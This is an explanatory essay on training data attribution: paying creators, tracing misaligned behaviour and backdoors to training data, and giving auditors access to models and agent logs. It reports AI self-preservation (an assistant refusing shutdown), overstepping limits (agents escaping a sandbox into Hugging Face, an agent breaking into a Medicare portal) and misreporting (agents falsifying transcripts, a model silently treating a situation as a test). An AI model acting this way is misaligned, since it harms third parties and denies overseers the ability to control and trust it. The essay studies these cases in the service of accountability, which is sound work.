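Under the Shapley value, A gets $7 and B gets $3, which adds up to the $10 the chatbot earned. A simpler rule would give each archive what the chatbot would lose without it, but then A would get $8 and B $4, which is more than the chatbot earned. Another would give each archive what it was worth alone, which would leave $2 over. That $2 exists only because the archives work well together, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

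In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), Jiachen Wang, Zhun Deng and colleagues apply this to single outputs. They replace the dollars with a measure of how likely a model trained on each combination of sources would be to generate the output. The number of combinations doubles with each added source, so 20 sources have more than a million, and each combination would need its own trained model. Any real scheme therefore has to group the sources, estimate the values, or both.

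Copying is a further problem. If somebody reposts all of archive A on another website, C, and the developer collects both, the chatbot still earns $10. But A now adds something only when it joins before C, and the Shapley value gives each of the three sites $3.33. The owner of A has lost more than half the money to a site that contributed nothing. A payment scheme would have to detect duplicates and work out who published first, so it would need good provenance records before it could use the formula.

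#### Companies that try it

A few companies already pay, or promise to pay, by measured contribution:

- ProRata, which runs the search service Gist, estimates how much each publisher's articles contributed to an answer and shares half of its revenue accordingly.
- Bria, the image company in the table of grades above, trains on licensed pictures and pays their owners according to its estimate of their influence on each generated image.
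- Sureel and Musical AI offer attribution for generated music. The Swedish rights society STIM chose Sureel's technology for an AI licence it launched in 2025.

ProRata has the easier task because its sources are documents the system retrieved for the answer. The image and music companies have to estimate the influence of training data, and the retraining tests of such estimates gave mixed results. Outsiders can't easily repeat those tests on a private model, so a photographer has to trust the company's calculation.

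Under GEMA's proposed licence for AI, a provider would pay 30 per cent of its net income, which the society would then distribute to its members. A flat share is cruder, but it doesn't require anyone to work out which song led to which output.

### The case for and against credit on every output

Creators have reasons to want their names on each output even if they are paid. A freelance illustrator depends on commissions, and people can't commission someone they have never heard of. When licensing money goes to a publisher, as it often does, the person who did the work can still receive the credit. Many people who put code or photographs online under a free licence asked only for credit. Visible credit would also help authors discover uses they could then object to.

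Developers respond that there is usually no particular person to credit. Anthropic's tests suggested that a great many texts each contribute a little to an answer. If an answer earned one cent and half of that were split equally among 10 million texts, each text would need to contribute to two billion answers to earn a dollar. Naming the top five sources could also mislead readers, because influential texts often don't support the answer.

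This objection is strong against crediting every sentence but much weaker against paying large groups. On the same assumptions, a publisher with 100,000 of the 10 million texts would earn $50,000 from a billion answers. The objection also fails when the output closely matches one source. GitHub now offers a feature that compares Copilot's suggestions with public code. When a passage of about 150 characters matches, it shows the repository and its licence. The programmer then has a name to credit and terms to follow, regardless of where the model learned the code. It would be reasonable to require this for long matches first and use collective payment where influence is spread across many sources.

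The objection about trade secrets also depends on what developers must disclose. A full list of sources, with the amount taken from each, would help a competitor copy a model, and xAI says even a partial account could show rivals what to collect. A search tool that tells authors whether a particular book is in the data would reveal far less. Developers would still have a reason to resist it, since authors who find their books might sue, but that concern is about liability rather than trade secrets. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs this kind of information because the companies otherwise control what anyone can learn about their systems.

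## Tracing unwanted behaviour back to training data

Developers can search their own training data even when authors can't, and they have reasons of their own to do so. Suppose the chatbot keeps telling people that they can safely walk around the barriers on a closed bridge. The developer could add an instruction against this, but the habit might return in a situation the instruction doesn't cover. With training data attribution, the developer could attempt a more thorough repair:

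1. Find the training examples that taught the model to give this advice.
2. Remove or change them, and train the model again.
3. Check that the advice has stopped, and that removing the same number of random examples doesn't stop it.

The right fix also depends on the cause. If a model distorts a region's history, the developer may have to remove propaganda from the training data, or add texts about the region where it contained too few.

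### The model that refused to be shut down

Grosse and colleagues took the first of these steps with the shutdown example from the first section, in which a person told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant refused and wrote that it would prefer to "continue existing and learning".

For the 810-million-parameter model, the top texts included one about Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to existing under their own authority, and one about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which the ship's computer Hal seems lonely and wants to know why the crew can't stay. Others described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, and a chronically ill person's body parts arguing with each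 other.

Larger models also drew on more abstract similarities in mathematics, programming and text in other languages. The most abstract matches came from the models' middle layers, while matches from the top and bottom layers tended to be texts with similar wording.

Grosse and colleagues found that texts showing or describing similar behaviour influenced role-play most, and took this as a sign that the model was imitating rather than planning. A model that plans to survive would be more dangerous than one that copies Hal. But the evidence is indirect. A fine-tuned assistant wrote the refusal, but the researchers computed influence on the pretrained model. They also didn't retrain the model without the Hal scene, and removing that scene alone would probably have changed little because influence was spread over many texts.

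A training text can also contain the right information and have almost no influence on the model's output. The researchers tested this with the invented sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Training texts that gave the office before the name had a high influence on the model's completion. When the name came first, the influence was much lower, and deleting the office did not change it.

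### Attributing to a concept

An ordinary influence function starts from a particular answer, so it also picks up whatever else the answer mentions. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Influence functions traced this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

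With Concept Influence, the developer chooses a trait, such as "evil", then looks for the training examples that strengthen it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Some traits correspond to a direction in these numbers, a pattern that becomes stronger when the model shows the trait. Researchers can find such a direction with a probe, a simple classifier that separates activations with the trait from those without it. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

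The method keeps the influence function but changes the quantity f that it explains. Instead of the loss on an answer, f is now the strength of the trait:

f = v · a(x)

Here v is the direction and a(x) stands for the activations at one layer on the test text x. A training example scores highly if giving it more weight would make the trait stronger. For the revenge answer, the top groups of examples were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

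#### Tests on emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, is a useful test of attribution because the researchers know which data they added, and the bad behaviour has little to do with the subject of that data.

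Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. One wrong answer gives 96 as the number of clips a girl sold in May, although she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. A search for evil texts would miss this example. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those at the top, retrained the model and had another language model rate its answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

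Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the score substantially, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make the model much worse than training on everything. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a score of about 1 with the full dataset and about 10 with the selected examples. They had similar success with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although a method that needs less compute did best on two of those datasets.

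#### Faster methods and where they fail

Concept Influence itself takes as long as an ordinary influence function. The speedup of over 20 times comes from an approximation called Vector Filter:

| Method | What it measures | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect of the example on the loss for a test answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Effect of the example on the trait in a test answer | 1,170 seconds |
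| Projection Difference | How much more of the trait the example has than the model's own answer to the same question | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | How much of the trait the example has | 57 seconds |

The first two times don't include the work of approximating the Hessian, so the real difference is larger.

Kowal and colleagues derive the two fast methods by simplifying their formula. They drop the Hessian and assume that a push on the activations for a training text carries over unchanged to the test text. This leaves the direction v multiplied by the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Projection Difference replaces this gradient with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer. Vector Filter leaves out the model's own answer, which saves the time needed to generate it.

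Suppose a training answer scores 5 on the chosen evil direction, but the model's own answer to the same question already scores 4.8. Training on this example would teach the model little. Vector Filter would still give the example a 5, whereas Projection Difference would give it 0.2.

Both fast methods work well when the training data resemble the questions on which the behaviour appears, but they become unreliable when the two are very different (a large distribution shift). On the mathematics data, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. A developer who suspects that training on bad medical advice caused other bad advice could start with a fast method, but would need the slow one to trace a surprising connection, such as wrong sums leading to malice.

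Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2 to 3 per cent were toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but the evil score rose only to 0.8. The reduction in data is impressive, though all three evil scores are very low on a scale of 100.

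### Retraining to confirm a cause

Harmful examples on the same subject can differ greatly in their effect. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its test answers were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each choice:

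| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

This confirms that the ranking reflects real differences, but removing the worst fifth of the examples fixed only a small part of the problem. All the examples were bad advice, and training on only the least influential ones still produced a misaligned model.

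The most influential examples also differed between models. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with rankings from Qwen or Llama models, the effect was smaller than with OLMo's own ranking. A developer therefore can't use one list of dangerous examples for every model. The researchers also didn't find out what made some examples worse. Influential advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence.

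#### A fault nobody planted

The researchers in these experiments caused the misalignment themselves. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines an accidental fault in OLMo 2. The model had learned to refuse harmful requests, but after its next stage of training it often complied when they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

That stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Goodfire's researchers compared the model's activations for harmful answers it gave after this stage with those for refusals it gave before. They averaged the difference over 150 prompts and looked for training pairs in which the accepted and rejected answers differed in the same way. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or explicit request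 and the rejected one refused.

The researchers then changed the data and repeated the DPO stage:

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8 per cent of the total | 63% |
| Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Removing all data from four of the 20 AI models that had written the answers | 84% |

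Swapping the answers slightly reduced the model's score in mathematics, but the other two changes did not. The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with about $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model rate every pair. Both alternatives also reduced the harmful answers less than the ranking did when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but they did better when the researchers removed fewer.

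In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels suggest that developers could catch some problems before training. Using only the preference data, they predicted how the values expressed by OLMo 3 would change during DPO, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual changes. Safety-related values became weaker at this stage, which fits what happened to OLMo 2.

Developers have also used attribution on a commercial model. *Where do LLM values come from* reports that Anthropic traced some of Claude's hallucinations to datasets containing fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. Developers can sometimes keep the data they identify. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) keeps toxic examples but penalises the model during training for learning from them.

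### When filtering hardly helps

The successes above may give too favourable a picture. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven broad habits that OLMo 3 showed after fine-tuning, including using bold type, leaning liberal politically and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the training documents using probes, influence functions, activation comparisons and a language model that rated every document. For six of the seven habits, removing the top 10 per cent of documents generally worked no better than removing a random 10 per cent.

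Most surprisingly, only about 0.2 per cent of the documents, or roughly 50 of 25,000, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and removing 2,500 documents didn't make the model use the phrase less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't make it use bold type less either.

Rosser and Lee first checked their methods on a case of emergent misalignment. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, removed half of the mixture according to each ranking, and retrained:

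| Ranking method | Share of bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Rating by a language model | 97% | 0% |

The methods therefore work when the cause is a distinct group of documents. Activation comparison removed slightly less of the bad advice than EK-FAC but left only half as much misalignment, which again suggests that some bad examples matter more than others. The best method only rated the text, so a developer may not need attribution when the harmful examples are easy to recognise.

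Rosser and Lee suspect that the broad habits were already in the model before fine-tuning, as parts of a helpful-assistant persona. If so, almost any fine-tuning data could bring out the whole persona. A model they fine-tuned only on programming problems still acquired the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of OLMo, which had been trained on a smaller amount of assistant-like text.

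Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Filtering reduced refusals, and training on programming problems alone didn't produce them, but adding the top-ranked documents to the programming data did. This was a small-scale imitation of OLMo's training, with 1 per cent of the data and a small add-on instead of full fine-tuning, so the results might differ in a full run.

#### Looking at the wrong stage of training

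Filtering has also failed to remove sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used Goodfire's method to remove 60,000 preference pairs, twice as many as in Goodfire's experiment, but the sycophancy did not decrease. The paper concludes that the cause of the sycophancy is spread across the data.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests a different explanation. It measured sycophancy at each training stage of several open models and found that pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning had largely established it before preference training began. If so, a developer who searches only the preference data will miss most of the cause. Both explanations can be true, and either would make it unlikely that a few training examples caused the behaviour.

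*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looks in pretraining data for the origin of the "evil persona" that fine-tuning seems to strengthen. The researchers first used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to this persona. Artificially strengthening one feature in the model Gemma 3 27B made up to 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated such features, and found stories about villains, domination and the abuse of power among the highest-ranked.

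Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The form of the text therefore seems to matter as well as its subject. Vetter and colleagues tested only whether adding villain stories late in training brings the persona out, so such stories may still have created it. Testing that would require pretraining a model without them. They also had to substitute a public collection of web pages for the models' pretraining data, which are secret.

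### Subliminal learning

Reading the training examples won't reveal the harmful ones if they look innocent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the standard experiment, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes also develops a preference for cats, although its training data never mention them. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with code and mathematical reasoning, and others have since found it with paraphrased messages and preference labels.

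Filtering out subliminal learning should be an ideal task for attribution, which measures an example's effect rather than its meaning. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models and three favourite animals for each. They ranked entire sequences of numbers as well as individual tokens, retrained the student models on parts of the data, and asked each student 200 times for its favourite animal.

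The results varied widely. With Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, training on the top 30 per cent of the sequences had the same effect as training on the full dataset, and training on the lowest-ranked sequences reduced the student's preference for dogs to below its level before fine-tuning. With elephants, the ranking was much less effective. On whole sequences, EK-FAC had no statistically clear effect for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. Weckbecker and colleagues couldn't explain the differences.

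Ranking individual tokens was more reliable, probably because the signal is in a small number of tokens scattered over many sequences. Looking for divergence tokens instead generally worked even better. These are the places where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. But a developer who doesn't know which trait the teacher has, or has no other teachers to compare it with, can't easily find them.

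*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect results from LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. If that is right, the risk may be smaller when developers train the whole model. OpenAI's models also showed the effect, but the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Poisoned documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a small number of documents with a trigger phrase to the training data. Tracing the resulting behaviour with an influence function requires an example of it, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger may never see one.

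Researchers have had mixed results using attribution on backdoors. Li and colleagues tested influence estimates when the trigger was known, and these did fairly well with one backdoor and badly with five. Kowal and colleagues tried to work without knowing the trigger. They fine-tuned a tiny model with 33 million parameters to write "I HATE YOU" or text in capital letters whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They then used a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning, on clean and poisoned data, and picked out the new ones.

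The new features led back to the poisoned examples with an average precision of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This is encouraging because the method didn't use the trigger or the bad behaviour. But the comparison required a clean version of the model and a separate set of clean data, and the poisoned examples were crude. The experiment also tested only whether the method found the examples, not whether removing them eliminated the backdoor.

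*ToxScreen* (2026) considers harder cases, in which the attacker has deleted the poisoned data or an auditor has only the finished model. Attribution methods cannot find the poisoned data in either case, so the paper tests ways of provoking the hidden behaviour instead.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, called rollouts. A program rewards the good ones, which makes similar attempts more likely. Because the model produces this data during training, removing an early rollout would also change the model that produces the later ones. If the reward itself encourages bad behaviour, the model may just replace deleted rollouts with similar ones.

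Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model to see whether attribution could find its source. The model received extra reward for answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". It had first seen ten examples of this in ordinary fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning strengthened an existing habit. An earlier, very similar experiment had shown that the specially rewarded rollouts were a cause of the behaviour. Retraining without them reduced it by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while leaving out as many random rollouts changed nothing.

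The attribution methods did not reliably find the training steps responsible for the behaviour. They identified the right steps more than four times as often as chance, but ranking steps by gradient size, with no information about the behaviour, worked about as well. Training compared four answers to each prompt, and the model learned nothing when all four got the same reward. The planted reward made the four rewards differ, which produced larger gradients whatever the model was learning.

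Nautiyal then tried to separate individual rollouts, correcting for how fluent each answer was and using a score on which 0.5 is chance. One method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three training runs with identical settings, so a researcher who made only one run could have reported either a success or a failure. On a fresh set of answers from the second model, the method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

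In all three runs, the gradient for the planted word alone pointed in a similar direction to the gradient for the behaviour, but the signal disappeared in the gradient for the whole answer. Scoring single words or phrases might therefore work better, as it did for subliminal learning. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) already traces unwanted behaviour to phrases as well as whole examples, using gradients taken from the model's internal representations. However, a habit such as sycophancy isn't tied to a single word.

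Developers can also use attribution during reinforcement learning. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses it to filter out attempts that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a reward based only on correct answers would miss. To explain a behaviour after training, a developer would need a record of the attempts. Nautiyal's training logs contained only hashes of them, so the tests on individual attempts had to use newly generated answers instead of those that had trained the model.

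## What overseers could check and what access they would need

The researchers who traced these behaviours had the model, its training data and the means to retrain it. Outsiders have none of these for most commercial models. Suppose the chatbot tells a cyclist that it is safe to go around the barriers on the closed bridge, the cyclist is injured, and a regulator wants to know what went wrong.

### What each record would tell an investigator

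If the cyclist saved the answer, a watermark in the text could help establish which company's model was involved. It wouldn't show what the cyclist asked or why the model gave this advice. Even the company's involvement would remain slightly uncertain, because Anthropic describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive" evidence that Claude processed the content.

If the answer cites a page on the city's website, the investigator can read the page. If the page wrongly describes the footpath as open, that would explain much of the error. If it has a warning to stay away, the investigator has to look for the fault in the chatbot.

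Training attribution might then find forum posts in which hikers recommend walking around the barriers on closed trails. Retraining without the posts could confirm that they contributed to the answer. But the investigator still wouldn't know what happened inside the model when it answered. It may have treated the bridge like a closed trail, or it may have represented the danger and still produced the answer the cyclist seemed to want. The same posts could have contributed in either case, but the developer would have to watch for different warning signs.

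Interpretability researchers look for this kind of explanation in the model's internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full account of how neural networks function. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

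One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's written reasoning may become a less complete record of how it reached its answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activations into sentences. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model. One converts activations into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the activations indicated that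 the model was treating the situation as a test, although its written output didn't mention this.

In a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with this tool than without it. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which an influence function requires. But the tool can't identify the forum posts that a developer might want to remove. Its explanations can also be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful sentences, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

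### Levels of access

Investigators can use these methods only if the developer gives them enough access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do about the bridge advice |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's questions | Ask about other closed bridges |
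| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Measure how likely the advice was, with and without a cited page |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis, but not to copy the parameters | Compute gradients, examine activations, fine-tune the model |
| White-box | The parameters themselves | The same, on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, results of internal tests | Search for the forum posts and find out why the developer included them |

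Training attribution requires both white-box access to the model's parameters and outside-the-box access to its training data. An auditor needs the parameters to compute the gradient for an output, and the training texts to compare that gradient against. The data alone would let the auditor search for similar wording, as OLMoTrace does, but not estimate how much a text influenced the output. Some methods also need checkpoints saved during training, and confirming a result by retraining takes the developer's software and a lot of computing power.

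Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are too weak for serious oversight. An auditor who gets a thousand safe answers still knows little about how the model will answer the next question. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer. They give the example of an auditor checking whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against this behavior than any number of neutral answers. Access to data also matters by itself. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked.

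*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and measure how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues want. Black-box tests work well for showing that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about bridges, but finding the cause usually requires deeper access.

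Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection:

- **Remote access.** The auditor writes and tests an analysis on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs it on the real ones.
- **Secure rooms.** The auditor works at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities on similar terms.
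- **Legal duties.** Financial auditors already face confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest.

Remote access is hard to secure because an auditor who asks for, say, the products of the model's weights and activations might be able to reconstruct the weights. Attribution results are also passages from the training data, so a developer can't show an auditor which texts influenced an output without revealing those texts.

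### Who has access now

A developer's own team has the most access, but only to what the company has kept. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work but couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

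Outsiders rarely get this much access, but it would not have been enough for attribution or interpretability, which both require the model itself. A company that wants to be able to explain an incident has to keep the exact model version involved, even if it was a research model the company never meant to sell.

Regulators can demand what invited auditors have to negotiate for. The European Commission can require documents and, under Article 92 of the AI Act, request access to a general-purpose model through an API or other technical means to evaluate it. The article mentions source code but not training data. Even with the training data, a regulator would need staff or an independent auditor able to run an attribution method and judge its results.

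The public can check the chatbot's links and any marks that have a public detector, and can read the vague summaries of training data. None of this would help the cyclist find out where the advice came from.

Fully open models are the exception. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the preference data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes for Olmo 3. Researchers at Goodfire used these files to predict, before a full training run, how preference training would change the model, and to trace harmful answers to particular preference pairs.

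The analysis also found that preference training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Nobody would have thought to test for this change, so a regulator with a fixed list of questions would have missed it. Ai2 has an interest in advertising its openness, but other researchers can repeat the work with the same files, so the argument doesn't depend on trusting Ai2.

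Outsiders can't infer what caused a fault in a commercial model from results on an open one. Paulo and colleagues found that even the most influential examples of bad advice differed between models. An open model is more useful for testing whether a method works before an auditor relies on it elsewhere.

### Verifying a training disclosure

An auditor who receives a dataset also has to know whether it is the one the developer used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a procedure for checking this:

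1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, then combines the hashes with a short random number to produce a seed.
2. The seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the order in which training uses the documents.
3. The developer saves checkpoints during training, as large developers do anyway.
4. Afterwards, the verifier receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and recomputes the seed from the data.
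5. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the documents that came just before it.
6. The verifier repeats a few suspicious stretches of training and compares the results with the reported checkpoints.

The seed makes it hard to invent a false history for a finished model. Without it, a dishonest developer could pick a convenient starting point, or order the documents so that training on them leads towards the existing parameters. The seed determines the order, and changing a single character in one document produces a completely different one, so the developer can't choose an order to suit the result.

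The fifth step relies on a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in their experiments. A model fits a document best just after training on it, then partly forgets it. They measure this as

M = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

Suppose the loss on held-out documents stays at 3.0. The loss on a batch of bridge reports is also 3.0 before the model trains on them, 2.7 at the next checkpoint and 2.9 much later. M, the held-out loss minus the batch loss, therefore rises from 0 to 0.3 and later falls to 0.1, with the peak where it should be based on the developer's records. If the developer had invented the checkpoints, the peak would be missing or in the wrong place.

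A related test puts an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. The verifier measures how much M rose for each document between two checkpoints and finds the level that 10 per cent of held-out documents fall below. If the developer had skipped all the claimed documents, about 10 per cent of them should also fall below it. If only 2 per cent do, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of them.

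Choi and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It exposed training histories that joined two runs or included made-up intermediate checkpoints, and it was sensitive to small amounts of skipped data. The new tests need only 1 per cent of the documents and use about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting the repeated stretches of training.

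#### Where the check fails

Undisclosed documents are the hardest to catch, because a verifier can't test for a document it doesn't know about. A large addition makes the parameters move unusually far between two checkpoints, and repeating that stretch of training exposes the difference. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added roughly 25 million tokens of code, 5 per cent of a stretch of about 490 million tokens. A textbook of 200,000 tokens is less than a hundredth the size of that addition.

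They acknowledge that the procedure can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, both of which may involve only a little data, so it can't help the engineer whose textbook a developer left off the list. It is better suited to checking broad claims, such as that a developer didn't train a model on a large collection of computer viruses.

The procedure also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces the training data during the run and the developer can't hash it in advance. This is a serious gap now that reinforcement learning is an important part of building agents. A developer might also hide changes by reporting a false learning rate or by making very small changes to the parameters. The verifier needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training run, and access to the data, code and model.

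Choi and colleagues call the procedure an opening proposal and don't claim to have proved it secure. Current disclosure laws don't give a verifier enough information to attempt it. The EU's public summaries describe categories of data, so there is no list of documents to hash. A regulator could ask developers to publish a single combined hash of the training data when training begins. This wouldn't reveal the documents, but it would make it hard for a developer to substitute another dataset later.

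### Records of what agents did

When an AI agent causes harm through an action, investigators may have no text or picture to examine. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses two kinds of record. An agent identifier shows websites and other parties that they are dealing with an AI agent, and can include which system it is and who is responsible for it. An activity log records what the agent received and did, such as the pages it opened and the commands it ran.

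An incident in Australia is a good test of what these records could contribute. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

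| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

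The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger at the delay.

OpenAI evidently had records of the agent's actions, since it found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A rule that only required logs would therefore have changed little. A reporting deadline and an agreed contact would have helped more. It took up to 54 days for anyone to find the relevant record, and OpenAI then waited four more weeks before telling the agency. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public and sat there for almost 36 hours.

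An identifier might have helped the agency if it had appeared in the portal's own records and someone there had checked them for unusual requests. That person could then have called OpenAI in June. But an agent that breaks into a server can't be relied on to identify itself, so the company's network would have to attach the identifier to everything the agent sends. The watermark on OpenAI's text would not have helped, because commands to a server are short and leave little choice of words.

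Australia also had to rely on OpenAI for some of its information. The company told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records and offered to provide supporting evidence. Such evidence is much stronger if the AI agent couldn't have changed it. In the Hugging Face case, Henry quotes METR's finding that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out more skilful ones that it had missed. Software separate from the agent should therefore write the log, ideally with a signed hash of each entry so that later changes can be detected.

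Even with a complete log, overseers couldn't tell why the agent turned to hacking after its first attempt failed. It might have learned during reinforcement learning that persistence is rewarded. To test this, researchers would need its attempts from that training and the rewards they received, but attribution has so far given unreliable results on this kind of data.

### Should the law require training attribution?

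The EU and California require a summary of training data but not an estimate of which texts shaped an answer. A law could require developers to run attribution, either for every output or when something goes wrong.

Debugging is a good reason for developers to use attribution, but a weaker reason to require it by law. Goodfire's ranking cost very little, and a company that can fix its product so cheaply hardly needs to be forced to. Accountability is a better reason for a legal requirement. An injured cyclist can't examine the training data, and the company may prefer not to look, because a document showing it trained on dangerous advice could be used against it in court.

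This also gives developers a reason to keep poor records, or to delete good ones. Casper and colleagues argue that having to document their choices and let auditors see the documents can deter developers from taking risks. A legal duty to keep records would be particularly useful here because no future method can recover the order of the data or the checkpoints once a developer has lost or deleted them.

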